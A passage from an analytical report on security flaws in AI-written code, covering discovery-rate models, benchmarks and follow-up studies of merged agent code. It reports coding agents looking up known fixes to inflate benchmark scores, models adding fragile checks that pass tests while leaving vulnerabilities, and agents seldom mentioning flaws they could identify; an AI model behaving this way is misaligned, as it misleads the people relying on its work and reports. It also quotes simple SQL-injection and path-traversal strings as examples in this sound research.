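The 0% for 2010 has a different cause. Kernel developers very likely found at least some of the 1,033 bugs introduced that year within twelve months, but Qu's method relies on the "Fixes:" line that names the introducing commit, and kernel developers had no such convention in 2010.

Corbet (2013), in *The linux-next and -stable trees*, reported from that October's Kernel Summit, an annual meeting of kernel developers, that some developers were proposing the "Fixes:" tag to help maintainers of older versions work out how far back a fix should go. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) dates the standard format to a commit of 24 October 2013. Before then, developers occasionally wrote "Fixes:" followed by a link to a bug report, which doesn't identify the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu and colleagues found fewer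 than 200 properly tagged commits in 2013, and the number has held steady at 11,000 to 13,000 a year only since 2019.

Developers who fixed a 2010 bug within a year did so by the end of 2011, almost two years before the format existed. Those fixes would hardly ever have entered Qu's data, so the 0% is an artefact of how developers kept their records.

The same gap inflates the average of 9.9 years, because the lifetimes missing from the record are the short ones. Suppose again that bugs surfaced at a constant rate, with a mean lifetime of 1,501 days. If developers had tagged every fix from October 2013 and none before, the recorded bugs from mid-2010 would have an average lifetime of about seven years. If they had started tagging only in 2019, the average would be about eleven. They actually adopted the tag gradually between those dates, so we would expect an average near Qu's 9.9 years even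 if bugs from 2010 were no harder to find than later ones.

The 31% for 2014 must be too low for the same reason. The tag explains less of the rise from 54% in 2018 to 69% in 2022, but bugs from 2018 had four more years to surface, so the comparison still isn't fair.

A better measure would have a complete denominator. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, an analysis of Linux carried out largely by Claude models, counts how many fixes a commit attracts at each age. Every commit is in the denominator from the day someone wrote it, whether or not anyone ever finds a mistake in it. Beale applied this first to commits that were themselves fixes:

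| Age of the earlier fix | Follow-up fixes per 1,000 fix-years, 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 314 | 267 | 275 |
| 30–180 days | 69 | 65 | 69 |
| 180 days–1 year | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| 1–3 years | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 3–5 years | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

(A thousand fixes watched for one year make 1,000 fix-years.) If developers had been finding mistakes sooner, the rates should have risen for young code and fallen for old code. Neither happened between 2018 and 2022. Developers may have made fewer mistakes and also found them faster, with the two effects cancelling out in young code, but then the rates for old code should still have fallen. So there was probably little progress in those years, whatever fuzzing achieved earlier.

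### How much a short study would see

If someone finds each flaw at a constant rate, with a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, the share found by time *t* is

share found = 1 − exp(−*t* / 1501 days)

| Time since the code was written | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|
| 21 days | 1.4% |
| 30 days | 2.0% |
| 90 days | 5.8% |
| 150 days | 9.5% |
| Six months | 11.4% |
| One year | 21.6% |
| Three years | 52% |
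| Five years | 70% |

Most studies of merged AI code have had observation periods in the upper half of this table. After 90 days, one in 17 vulnerabilities would have surfaced. A program with 50 vulnerabilities would have a 5% chance of none surfacing in that time. A program with 12 would have the same chance of none surfacing over a full year.

Comparisons between old and new code can be badly misleading. Suppose AI-written and human-written code have the same number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines, but the AI-written code is six months old and the human-written code is five years old. People will have found 11.4% of the flaws in the AI-written code and 70% of those in the human-written code, so counting known flaws per thousand lines would make the AI-written code look about six times as safe. Comparing code of the same age avoids this error if people search both kinds equally hard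 and the flaws in both are equally easy to find.

The curve slightly overestimates how quickly flaws surface, even for the data it is based on. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared it with their measured lifetimes and found that it predicts 11.7% of flaws surface within 188 days, when 10% actually did. For 376 days, the figures are 22.1% and 20%. The gap never exceeds 2.5 percentage points, which is good for such a simple formula. The curve is least reliable in the first few weeks because the method for dating a single flaw is typically off by years.

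Przymus and colleagues found even longer delays between a flaw's introduction and its fix. Only 1.4% of the fixes in their data came within a month, and over 89% took more than a year. But these figures overstate the time to discovery, because the study counts old flaws several times and measures the time until each old branch received the fix.

The optimistic case uses Qu's figure for Linux bugs of every kind, 57% of which developers found within a year. If a study finds ten flaws in code during its first year, a 57% discovery rate implies that the code started with about 18 flaws, while a 21.6% rate implies about 46. The choice of discovery curve affects this estimate more than most of the things such a study could measure carefully.

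A constant rate describes ordinary bugs poorly, because many surface almost at once and the rest take a very long time. If 57% surfaced every year, only about 1.5% would survive for five years, but 13.5% of Qu's bugs did. Beale's rates show the same pattern, with fixes getting follow-ups more than fifty times as often per day in their first month as in their fourth and fifth years.

Six months of observation is quite informative about ordinary mistakes. In Beale's data on follow-up fixes to ordinary commits, 61% of the fixes made within two years came in the first 180 days. On the curve for vulnerabilities, six months would reveal only 30% of what two years would. A flaw that a standard tool can detect, such as the one in `find_orders`, presumably behaves more like an ordinary bug. A missing bounds check in rarely used code is more likely to follow the slower curve for vulnerabilities. The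 flaws found in a short study will mostly be of the first sort, so they aren't a fair sample of those in the code.

### What growth does to the average age

There is a further complication when the amount of new code is growing quickly. Suppose programmers now introduce *N* flaws a year, and that this number grows at a rate *g*. Then *a* years ago they were introducing *N*·exp(−*ga*) flaws a year. Suppose also that people find each latent flaw at a constant rate *r*, so that a share exp(−*ra*) of the flaws from *a* years ago is still latent. Multiplying the two gives the latent flaws of each age:

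latent flaws of age *a* = *N* · exp(−(*r* + *g*)*a*)

Since *r* is the same for all of them, the flaws that people find today are a random sample of the latent ones and have the same mix of ages. That mix is an exponential distribution, so

mean age of the flaws found today = 1 / (*r* + *g*)

Adding up the latent flaws of all ages gives *N*/(*r* + *g*). Adding up all the flaws that anyone has ever introduced gives *N*/*g*. Dividing the first by the second,

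share still latent = *g* / (*r* + *g*)

For example, suppose the number of new flaws doubles every year, so *g* = ln 2 = 0.693. A mean lifetime of 1,501 days corresponds to *r* = 0.243 per year, so *g* + *r* = 0.936. Flaws found today then have a mean age of 1/0.936, or 1.07 years, although the average flaw is found only after 4.1 years. Of all flaws ever introduced, 0.693/0.936, or 74%, are still latent.

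With yearly doubling, half of all flaws are less than a year old, so most of the flaws available to find are young. Someone who looked only at the discoveries would wrongly conclude that flaws are found after about a year and that the worst was over.

This result is known in epidemiology. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2019) derives it for contact tracing, where investigators work backwards from a newly infected person to whoever infected them. While an epidemic is growing, recent infections outnumber older ones, so the traced intervals between infections come out too short.

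In principle, one can reverse the calculation and estimate *r* as 1/*m* − *g*, where *m* is the observed mean age. But the result is very sensitive to small errors in *m*. With yearly doubling, an observed mean age of 0.95 years implies a true mean lifetime of 2.8 years, while 1.2 years implies 7.1 years. Charniga and colleagues also warn that correcting for both growth and right truncation overcorrects. Researchers need the truncation correction if they group flaws by date of introduction, as in Qu's table, and the growth correction if they group them by date of discovery.

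For AI-written code, growth is arguably a smaller problem than the code's youth. Suppose coding agents began work two years ago and have introduced flaws at a steady rate since. With the same *r*, 79% of those flaws would still be latent. If the rate had doubled each year instead, 84% would be. Most of the flaws would be latent in either case because the code is young.

### What the 1,501 days leave out

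The same argument applies to 0.243, the figure that all these calculations start from. Alexopoulos and colleagues could measure only flaws that somebody had found, in projects that were growing. If programmers in those projects introduced 10% more flaws each year, the measured figure is *r* + *g*. The true *r* would be 0.148, which means a mean lifetime of 6.8 years and only 14% of flaws found in the first year. The good fit of the exponential curve doesn't show whether there was such growth, because the ages of the discovered flaws follow an exponential curve with or without it.

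Other omissions have the opposite effect and make the estimate of remaining flaws too high. The CVE data lack many of the quickest discoveries, those that developers make before a release. Programmers also delete or rewrite code without learning that it was flawed. The formula counts such flaws as latent, but they can now do harm only on machines that still run the old version. If people replace AI-written code sooner than they replaced C code in the Linux kernel, they could remove many flaws this way.

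The projects were also all in C or C++, and the data end before AI tools began to find vulnerabilities in large numbers. A higher *r* changes the results as follows, again with yearly doubling:

| Discovery rate | Mean lifetime | Found within 90 days | Found within a year | Mean age of flaws found today | Still latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.243 | 4.1 years | 5.8% | 21.6% | 1.07 years | 74% |
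| Twice as high | 2.1 years | 11.3% | 38.5% | 0.85 years | 59% |
| Three times as high | 1.4 years | 16.5% | 52% | 0.70 years | 49% |
| Ten times as high | 5 months | 45% | 91% | 0.32 years | 22% |

These values assume the new rate has applied long enough to work through the backlog. Doubling *r* halves the true lifetime but lowers the observed mean age by only a fifth, because the average depends mostly on growth. The age of newly discovered flaws is therefore a poor measure of whether discovery is getting faster. Even a tenfold increase in *r* would leave more than half of the flaws hidden after 90 days, though very few after a year.

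A threefold increase in fixes has already occurred, at least for older Linux code. Beale compared the number of fixes that Linux code received in 2026 with the normal number for code of the same age. Code more than six months old received 1.5 times the normal number in the first quarter, 2.5 times in the second and 3.9 times in the third. Beale puts the third-quarter figure at about three after allowing for more complete records.

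Younger code had no such increase. For earlier fixes between 30 and 180 days old, there were 69 follow-ups per 1,000 fix-years in 2025 and 72 from May to September 2026. For those under 30 days old, the rate fell by about half, from 275 to 133. Developers may have begun to catch more mistakes before merging, or they may have been too busy with old mistakes to find new ones. Either way, a study that follows AI-written code for its first six months can't assume that flaws now surface three times as fast.

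## Controlled experiments: how often AI models write vulnerable code

To measure how often AI models write vulnerable code, researchers can give a model a task in which a particular mistake is easy to make, then check for that mistake as soon as the model has finished. An experiment takes days, whereas waiting for flaws to surface can take years, and the researchers already know that a model wrote the code.

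### How a test works

A test built around `find_orders` could run like this:

1. The model gets a small web shop and an instruction to add an order search. The instruction usually says nothing about security, because the researchers want to see what the model does by default.
2. Functional tests check that a search for Alice returns Alice's orders.
3. A security check looks for SQL injection. It may be static analysis of the source code or a real attack, in which a script starts the shop and searches for `' OR '1'='1`.

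The researchers repeat this over many tasks and report the share of answers that pass.

Code can pass functional tests and still be vulnerable, even when the whole task was to remove the vulnerability. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious CVEs. The models often added fragile checks that made the tests pass but left the root cause in place.

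Static analysis misses flaws that nobody has written a pattern for, and it also raises false alarms. If the shop made sure that a name contained only letters before calling `find_orders`, the attack would fail, but a scanner might still report the line. A score from static analysis can therefore be too low or too high.

Testing a program with real attacks raises no false alarms, but it can miss a flaw if the test uses the wrong attack. Sun and colleagues took their web tasks from AutoBaxBench, a collection of programming tasks with ready-made exploits, and found that different tasks tested the same type of flaw with different attacks. One type is path traversal, where a visitor asks for a file such as `../../passwords` to get outside the folder that the program is supposed to share. A program that blocked only the plain version of this attack could pass some of the original tests. Sun and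 colleagues therefore pooled the attacks, and every relevant program is now tested with the plain version, several encoded versions, one with backslashes and one with a full path.

One flaw can also hide another. In one application, the attack on badly protected credentials finds nothing if the program also fails to check who is making the request, because the missing check has already exposed the data.

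For these reasons, the share of programs that survive the attacks is an upper bound on the share that are secure. If 60 out of 100 survive, at most 60 are secure, and the true number could be much lower.

The researchers pick tasks in which mistakes are likely, so the failure rate in such a test also doesn't measure the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. Much ordinary code, such as a function that adds up shipping costs, offers no opportunity for SQL injection.

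### The first studies

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reported the best-known early result. It tested GitHub Copilot, which completed code as a programmer typed, in 89 security-sensitive situations. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable.

Copilot's users could reject a bad suggestion, so other researchers studied people using assistants. Two studies from 2022 came to different conclusions. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people short tasks such as encrypting a message or querying a database. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, in *Lost at C*, had 58 students program a shopping list in C. Those with an assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than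 those without one.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In encryption, a single bad choice, such as an outdated algorithm, makes the whole answer insecure, and an assistant can introduce it with one suggestion. In a C program that manages its own memory, students make many mistakes even without an assistant. The measures also differed. Perry and colleagues graded whole answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs relative to the amount of code, which favors an assistant that helps people write more code.

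The later study *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2024) also suggests that the effect depends on the task. Its 25 participants wrote more secure solutions to a harder problem when they used Copilot, but the study found no difference on an easier one. All of these studies were small and used models that are long out of date. They also provide little evidence about coding agents.

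### Veracode's series

The longest-running current series of tests comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), Veracode wrote 80 programming tasks, each with a gap that a model can fill securely or insecurely, and ran its own static analysis on the results. In the first round, in July 2025, it tested more than 100 models, which introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases.

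A year later, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in the first round. On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain since the series began.

| Round | Average pass rate | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | not given |
| October 2025 | not given | 72% (GPT-5 Mini) |
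| July 2026 | 56% | 68% (GPT-5.5) |
| October 2026 | 62% | 73% (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol) |

Veracode presented 73% as a record that beat a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, on the same 80 tasks it used in the first round. One percentage point is less than one task in 80, so the best score hardly changed in a year, and any overall gain came from other models.

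The gain is also uneven. The blogger Jeroen Vonk went through the October results in detail. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, lists the pass rates for the four types of flaw that Veracode tests:

| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
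| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

In cross-site scripting, a website displays one visitor's text in a way that lets it run as a program in another visitor's browser. A product review, for example, could contain a script that steals the login of everyone who reads it. In log injection, an attacker types a line break and some invented text into a form, and the text then looks like a separate, genuine entry in the server's log.

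The two types with high scores have simple remedies that don't depend much on the rest of the program: use a placeholder, or pick a modern algorithm. Cross-site scripting often has one too, since many web frameworks neutralise text automatically, and Veracode attributes the small gain there to models recognising the pattern. For log injection, the model has to know which data came from a visitor, perhaps several functions earlier, and follow it to the log. That pass rate has stayed near 12% in every round. (I would not read the 12% too literally, if one may put it so: some logging libraries neutralise line breaks by themselves, and a scanner may not take that into account.)

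Vonk noticed that the four October figures average 50.4%, far below the headline figure of 62%. In July, the four averaged 49.3%, so they rose by about one point while the headline figure rose by six. Giving some types more weight than others can't explain the six-point rise, because none of the four rose by more than three points. Perhaps the breakdown and the headline figure cover different sets of models. Veracode hasn't published the weights, so it is hard to tell whether a typical model improved by one point or by six.

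The six-point increase doesn't necessarily mean that any particular model improved. Veracode tested 11 new models in July and 18 in October, and adding stronger models to the list can raise the average by itself.

In the July report, pass rates varied little with a model's specialisation or size. Models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, while large models averaged 53% and small and medium ones 51%. In October, Java had the lowest pass rate, at 31%, while the other three languages, Python, C# and JavaScript, ranged from 57% to 64%.

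Veracode reports whether the code is free of syntax errors, which it nearly always is, and whether it passes the scan, but not whether it does its job. So a model could in principle avoid flaws by leaving out the difficult part of the task.

### Tests that require working code

Other tests count an answer as a success only if it is both correct and secure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one, SusVibes, from 200 feature requests in real open-source projects, choosing requests where the human programmers' code had contained a vulnerability. An agent gets the code base as it was before the feature existed and has to add it.

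In July 2026, the researcher Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older test of short code snippets. Checkmarx, which sells security tools for software developers, paid for the work but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. According to *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the answers were both correct and free of the flaw the task was designed to expose.

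These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that the models are more careless than people. SusVibes includes only tasks that human programmers failed, so any model score above zero is better than theirs. This selection makes the comparison unfair to people, just as a collection of tasks that a model had failed would be unfair to the model.

Kabanov thinks the models mostly know what secure code requires and fail to apply it. When he asked them directly, they could often name the right defence. In several cases that he checked by hand, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version anyway. He tried four ways of closing the gap:

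| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to follow security best practice | 1 to 8 points better on tasks in real code bases |
| Have the model reason harder | No more secure, and half as many working solutions |
| Have it list possible attacks before writing code | 43% to 49% correct and secure |
| Add a security review afterwards as well | 47% to 56% correct and secure |

The last two changes clearly help, but about half of the tasks still failed, and writing the code with all the extra checks cost four to five times as much as writing it without them.

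The result for harder reasoning seems to contradict Veracode's July report, in which reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) averaged 56% and the others 51%. But Veracode compared different models, and the reasoning models may differ in many other ways, such as being newer. Kabanov changed only the amount of reasoning, which is a better test of its effect. *A.S.E* (2025), which introduced another test set in whole code bases, also reports that a larger reasoning budget doesn't necessarily produce better code.

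Scores on SusVibes can be too high because the projects and their fixes are public. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* tested 13 combinations of agent and model and found that many agents had looked up the known fix. This inflated some results by a factor of up to 42. After Endor Labs added a step to catch such cheating, the best security score was 17.3%.

That is well below Kabanov's figures, but the two tests used different sets of agents and may have treated cheating differently, so the gap doesn't show which is more accurate. Endor Labs, which also sells security tools, slightly exaggerates its result. Its *Is AI Coding Safe?* states that about 83% of the code from the best agents contains vulnerabilities, but that figure appears to be 100% minus the 17.3%, in which case it also counts code that failed because it didn't work.

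Attack-based tests of complete web applications gave similar results. For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the server side of small web applications, then attacked the results. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, got 62% of the applications to work. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. Sun and colleagues took their web tasks from AutoBaxBench, a newer collection in the same style, for which an AI system helped write the tasks and exploits. All three projects are academic, and their research teams overlap.

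### Do newer models write fewer flaws?

Sun and colleagues, citing AutoBaxBench among others, write that newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities, but Veracode saw practically no change until October. SiliconANGLE's *Study finds newer LLMs introduce more severe coding bugs* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Sonar, a company that sells static analysis, found that newer models made more severe mistakes even as they scored higher on coding tests. Sonar tested five models on more than 4,400 Java tasks.

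Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers count. Suppose that a third of working programs are secure, for both an older and a newer model. If the older model gets half of its programs to work, it will score 17% on a test that requires programs to be both working and secure. If the newer one gets 90% to work, it will score 30%. The score has almost doubled, although a working program is as likely to be vulnerable as before.

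| Per 100 tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't work | 50 | 10 |
| Works and is secure | 17 | 30 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 33 | 60 |

The last row matters most for latent vulnerabilities, because people throw away code that doesn't work. In this example, the better model produces almost twice as many vulnerable programs that someone might use. Kabanov's results are fairly similar to the right-hand column.

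The type of flaw tested explains some of the remaining differences between results. Recent models score well on tests with a lot of SQL injection and very poorly on tests with a lot of log injection. Sonar's finding concerns the severity of flaws rather than their frequency, and the models it tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

Newer models probably make somewhat fewer simple, well-documented mistakes, but there is little sign that they have improved on flaws that can be avoided only by following data through a program. The progress is also small compared with the growth in the amount of code. Veracode's headline failure rate fell from 44% to 38% between July and October 2026, a drop of about a seventh. If a company's flaw rate fell by a seventh while its output rose eightfold, as Anthropic's output per typical engineer did between 2024 and the second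 quarter of 2026, the company would produce almost seven times as many flaws.

### Agents copy flaws from the code around them

Most of these tests treat security as a property of the model. But an agent adding a feature to an existing product also reads the product's code, which may contain vulnerabilities. Pearce and colleagues noticed in 2021 that a secure or vulnerable example in the prompt changed what Copilot wrote. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich, funded by a Swiss government grant, tested whether existing code has the same effect when a coding agent explores a code base by itself.

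The researchers gave agents the same task several times and changed only the security of nearby code. In the first of two experiments, agents had to write a new web application in a folder next to finished ones. There were 96 tasks, made up of 24 applications in each of four programming languages. The neighbouring applications, up to five per task, were unrelated to the new one, except that the same types of flaw could occur in them. Each neighbour had a secure and an insecure version, and both worked. The researchers also ran every task with no neighbours.

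The table gives the change in the share of correct and secure applications, in percentage points, compared with having no neighbours:

| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 |

An average drop of 3.4 points is small. Each agent wrote every application three times, giving 288 programs per condition. With a sample that size, a difference of three or four points for a single agent could easily be due to chance.

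Other results make chance a less likely explanation. The effect was in the expected direction for all three agents and with both kinds of neighbour. With an instruction to follow the existing code style, it grew when the researchers increased the number of neighbours from one to five. That instruction alone doubled GLM 5.3's loss, from 4.5 points to 9.0. When the neighbours contained only types of flaw that couldn't occur in the new application, the changes were small and inconsistent. So the agents picked up the particular mistakes that fitted their task, rather than becoming careless in general.

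The gap between secure and insecure surroundings was about four and a half times as large in the second experiment, which used real C and C++ projects. The researchers started from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known memory vulnerabilities, each with its repair and an input that triggers the flaw. In 804 cases the repair changed a single function, and 253 of those had similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand and kept 20.

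For each case, the researchers removed the code around the flaw and had the agent write the missing code from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention the danger. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary protection, such as a bounds check, in one version of the project and lacked it in the other. An answer counted as a success if the project compiled and the input known to crash it no longer did.

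In one case, the similar code was in a neighbouring file that deals with smart cards. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file before writing its own code. The agent included the bounds check when the file contained one and left it out otherwise.

All five agents, including the newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did much worse when the surrounding code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol fell the most, from 91% to 42%. In the web experiment, the average gap between secure and insecure surrounding code was only 7.8 points.

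Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was so much larger because agents had to use the surrounding code to fill the gap, whereas they could ignore the neighbouring web applications. That seems right, but the selection of cases must matter as well. The researchers looked for places with a close parallel elsewhere in the same project, so 35 points is roughly the effect to expect when a good template is available. Many changes to real software have no such template. Twenty cases from five projects is also a small sample. The functional check was weak too, because an agent could get full marks for half-finished code that compiled but never reached the dangerous step, though this affects the scores themselves more than the difference between the two versions.

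Instructions changed the size of the effect in the C and C++ projects without removing it:

| Instruction | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to bring in bugs, or follow security best practice | 11 to 32 points |

Asking the agents to follow the project's style, a normal request to make of a programmer, made matters worse. In the web experiment, the warning about bugs reduced the harm from insecure nearby code compared with the style instruction, but it also reduced the benefit from secure nearby code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, rather than distinguishing secure code from insecure code. Even with a reminder about security, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% when the surrounding code was secure and only 68% when it was insecure.

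When asked whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, three agents identified the exact flaw in an average of 69.9% of their vulnerable C and C++ answers. GPT-6 Astra did best (75.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 did worst (64.2%). But the agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in its closing message in 11.8% of vulnerable answers, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

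The researchers asked the extra question only about code that they knew to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show that asking it could remove 70% of the flaws. An agent that reported a missing bounds check everywhere would do very well on this measure but be of little use to a programmer. Kabanov's results are a better guide to what a review achieves in practice. Adding a review to an agent that had already listed the possible attacks raised the share of correct and secure answers from 43–49% to 47–56%.

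When the researchers instead asked the agents why they had written the code that way, the agents cited a similar flaw elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. AI models' explanations of their own behaviour aren't always reliable, but the experiment had already shown that the other code caused the difference in results.

Old vulnerabilities can therefore spread into new code. If a human programmer wrote the flawed `find_orders` in 2015 and nobody noticed the flaw, an agent asked for an invoice search in 2026 may copy its pattern. The next agent then finds two examples of the same mistake. Sun and colleagues worry that code bases could get steadily worse in this way, though they tested only a single step. A well-kept code base might instead get better as agents add to it, since secure neighbouring code in the web experiment helped slightly more than insecure code hurt.

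Copied flaws may be easier to remove than unrelated ones. Once someone has found the original, searching the same project for similar code could turn up the copies, including some only weeks old.

### Flaws without a test, and flaws in use

An experiment can count only the flaws it checks for. Veracode checks for four types and Sun and colleagues' web tasks for seven, while the CWE list has hundreds. SusVibes covers a wider range because its tasks come from real vulnerabilities, but only ones that somebody has found. Nobody would have written a test for the 19-year-old netfilter leak without knowing about the bug, so these experiments are probably worst at measuring the flaws that stay hidden longest.

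The experiments also cannot measure how long a vulnerability lasts, because the code is never used, reviewed, fuzzed or attacked. Veracode's results include only flaws that a commercial scanner found immediately. Such a flaw might last a few minutes at a company that scans each change before merging, but years at one that never scans. The two companies could therefore end up with very different numbers of latent vulnerabilities from the same failure rate, whether 38% or 44%.

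## Follow-up studies: what happens to AI-written code after it is merged

Experiments end once the model has produced its code. To find out what happens afterwards, researchers have to follow code in real projects, where people review it, build on it and sometimes discard it. Most of the studies that do this appeared in 2026. Researchers must first identify which code is AI-written, but a version history records who committed a change, not who or what wrote it.

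### Bot accounts, co-author lines and branch names

Coding agents often leave traces that identify their work. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account. Claude Code by default names Claude as a co-author in the commit message. OpenAI's Codex works on branches whose names begin with `codex/`. Several of these studies use AIDev, a public data set that relies on such traces. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub before August 2025.

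Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched more widely in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They looked for the accounts, names and email addresses of AI tools in every commit of GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (similar to likes), and found about 302,600 matching commits in 6,299 projects.

Before agents were common, researchers relied on programmers to disclose that they had used AI. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments like "by ChatGPT" or "with GitHub Copilot". They discarded 280 files because the search had matched the word "from" in a line that loads a software library, not in a comment.

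All these methods miss code that a developer copied from a chat window or accepted from an autocomplete tool, since it looks like the developer's own. They can also attribute human work to an agent. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made every substantive change in 67% of them, a person had also contributed in 22%, and a person had made all the substantive changes in 6%. The rest were unclear.

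The human side of the comparison has the same problem. For *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers checked 200 pull requests that AIDev lists as human. An estimated 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description, and 21% came from bots that do routine tasks such as updating libraries. Neither problem was big enough to change the direction of their results. But nobody can count the AI use that left no trace, and it makes the two sides look more alike than they are. Liu and colleagues did without a human baseline because they thought a clean one would be too hard to build. Building one will presumably get harder as AI writes more of the code.

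### Flaws that a scanner already knows about

Static analysis lets researchers study bugs without the long wait for someone to discover them. If a scanner flags a line on the day it is committed, they only have to check later whether the problem is still there.

Liu and colleagues ran scanners on every changed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript file as it was before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to a commit only if the problem was new and on a line that the commit had changed. They counted 484,366 such problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs of untidy code such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7%, or 22,687, were security issues. About 1.7% of the commits introduced a security issue.

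Many of the security issues are probably harmless. The most common warning, 38% of the total, concerns file paths that a program builds from parts, which is dangerous only if an attacker can influence one of the parts. Liu and colleagues deliberately counted risky habits along with exploitable flaws. They checked 99 problems of all types by hand and found 14 false alarms, but a random sample of that size would contain only about five security issues, so the check is little help in judging the security warnings.

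Some were plainly real. In Data Formulator, a Microsoft tool for making charts, GitHub Copilot added a function that pasted a user-supplied table name into an SQL command, the same mistake as in `find_orders`. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks, until the maintainer rewrote the code.

To see how long such problems last, Liu and colleagues looked for each one in the latest version of its project:

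| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The odd thing about these figures is that age makes so little difference. If people removed problems at a steady rate, hardly any of the oldest group would be left. Instead, nearly four fifths of the problems in the youngest group had already gone, and the older groups look much the same. Apparently most problems disappear within weeks, and those that don't may stay for a long time. (The groups contain different code from different periods, so this is a guess about a process from four snapshots.)

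Some of the problems that disappeared early may not have been fixed in published code. Liu and colleagues collected commits from all branches, including drafts that developers may have cleaned up before merging or never merged. They also counted a problem as gone if somebody deleted the whole file.

The researchers' hand check of their tracking gives another reason to think the 22.7% may understate how long a typical problem lasts. The tracking was right in 84.8% of cases, and the error rates they give imply that 48 of the 99 problems in the sample were still there, about twice the overall share. They drew the sample from 100 commits, so the few commits that add hundreds of problems at once probably influenced it less than they influenced the total.

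Liu and colleagues break survival down by age but not by type of problem, so they give no survival rate for security issues alone. The overall rate hardly narrows it down, because the rate for all other problems would be about 19% if every security issue had survived and about 24% if none had. The study also found that AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed, but removed slightly more code smells than they introduced. This fits the idea that agents and their users fix the problems that are easy to see.

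Schreiber and Tippe's older scan covers 7,703 files in the same three languages, with nine tenths of the files attributed to ChatGPT. The scanner found at least one weakness from the CWE list in 12.1% of the files they could analyse. The share was 16% to 19% for Python and lower for the other two languages. They had no human-written code for comparison, and they assumed that AI wrote everything below the comment crediting it. In half of the vulnerable files, the first flaw was more than 43 lines below that comment, so a person could have written some of the flawed code.

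The scan was a single snapshot, so it could not measure how long the flaws lasted. But Schreiber and Tippe archived their search results, and the code in them is now at least two years and nine months old. Checking those files again would cover a longer period than any of the newer studies.

### Reverts and early fixes

Scanners miss flaws that don't match a known pattern, so other researchers have tracked what projects later did with the code, assuming that people will undo or repair bad changes.

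*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, all from AIDev and dating from December 2024 to July 2025. The most relevant of its five measures here are signs of security flaws and reverts, in which a project undoes a whole change. Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that suggest flaws, such as a password written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

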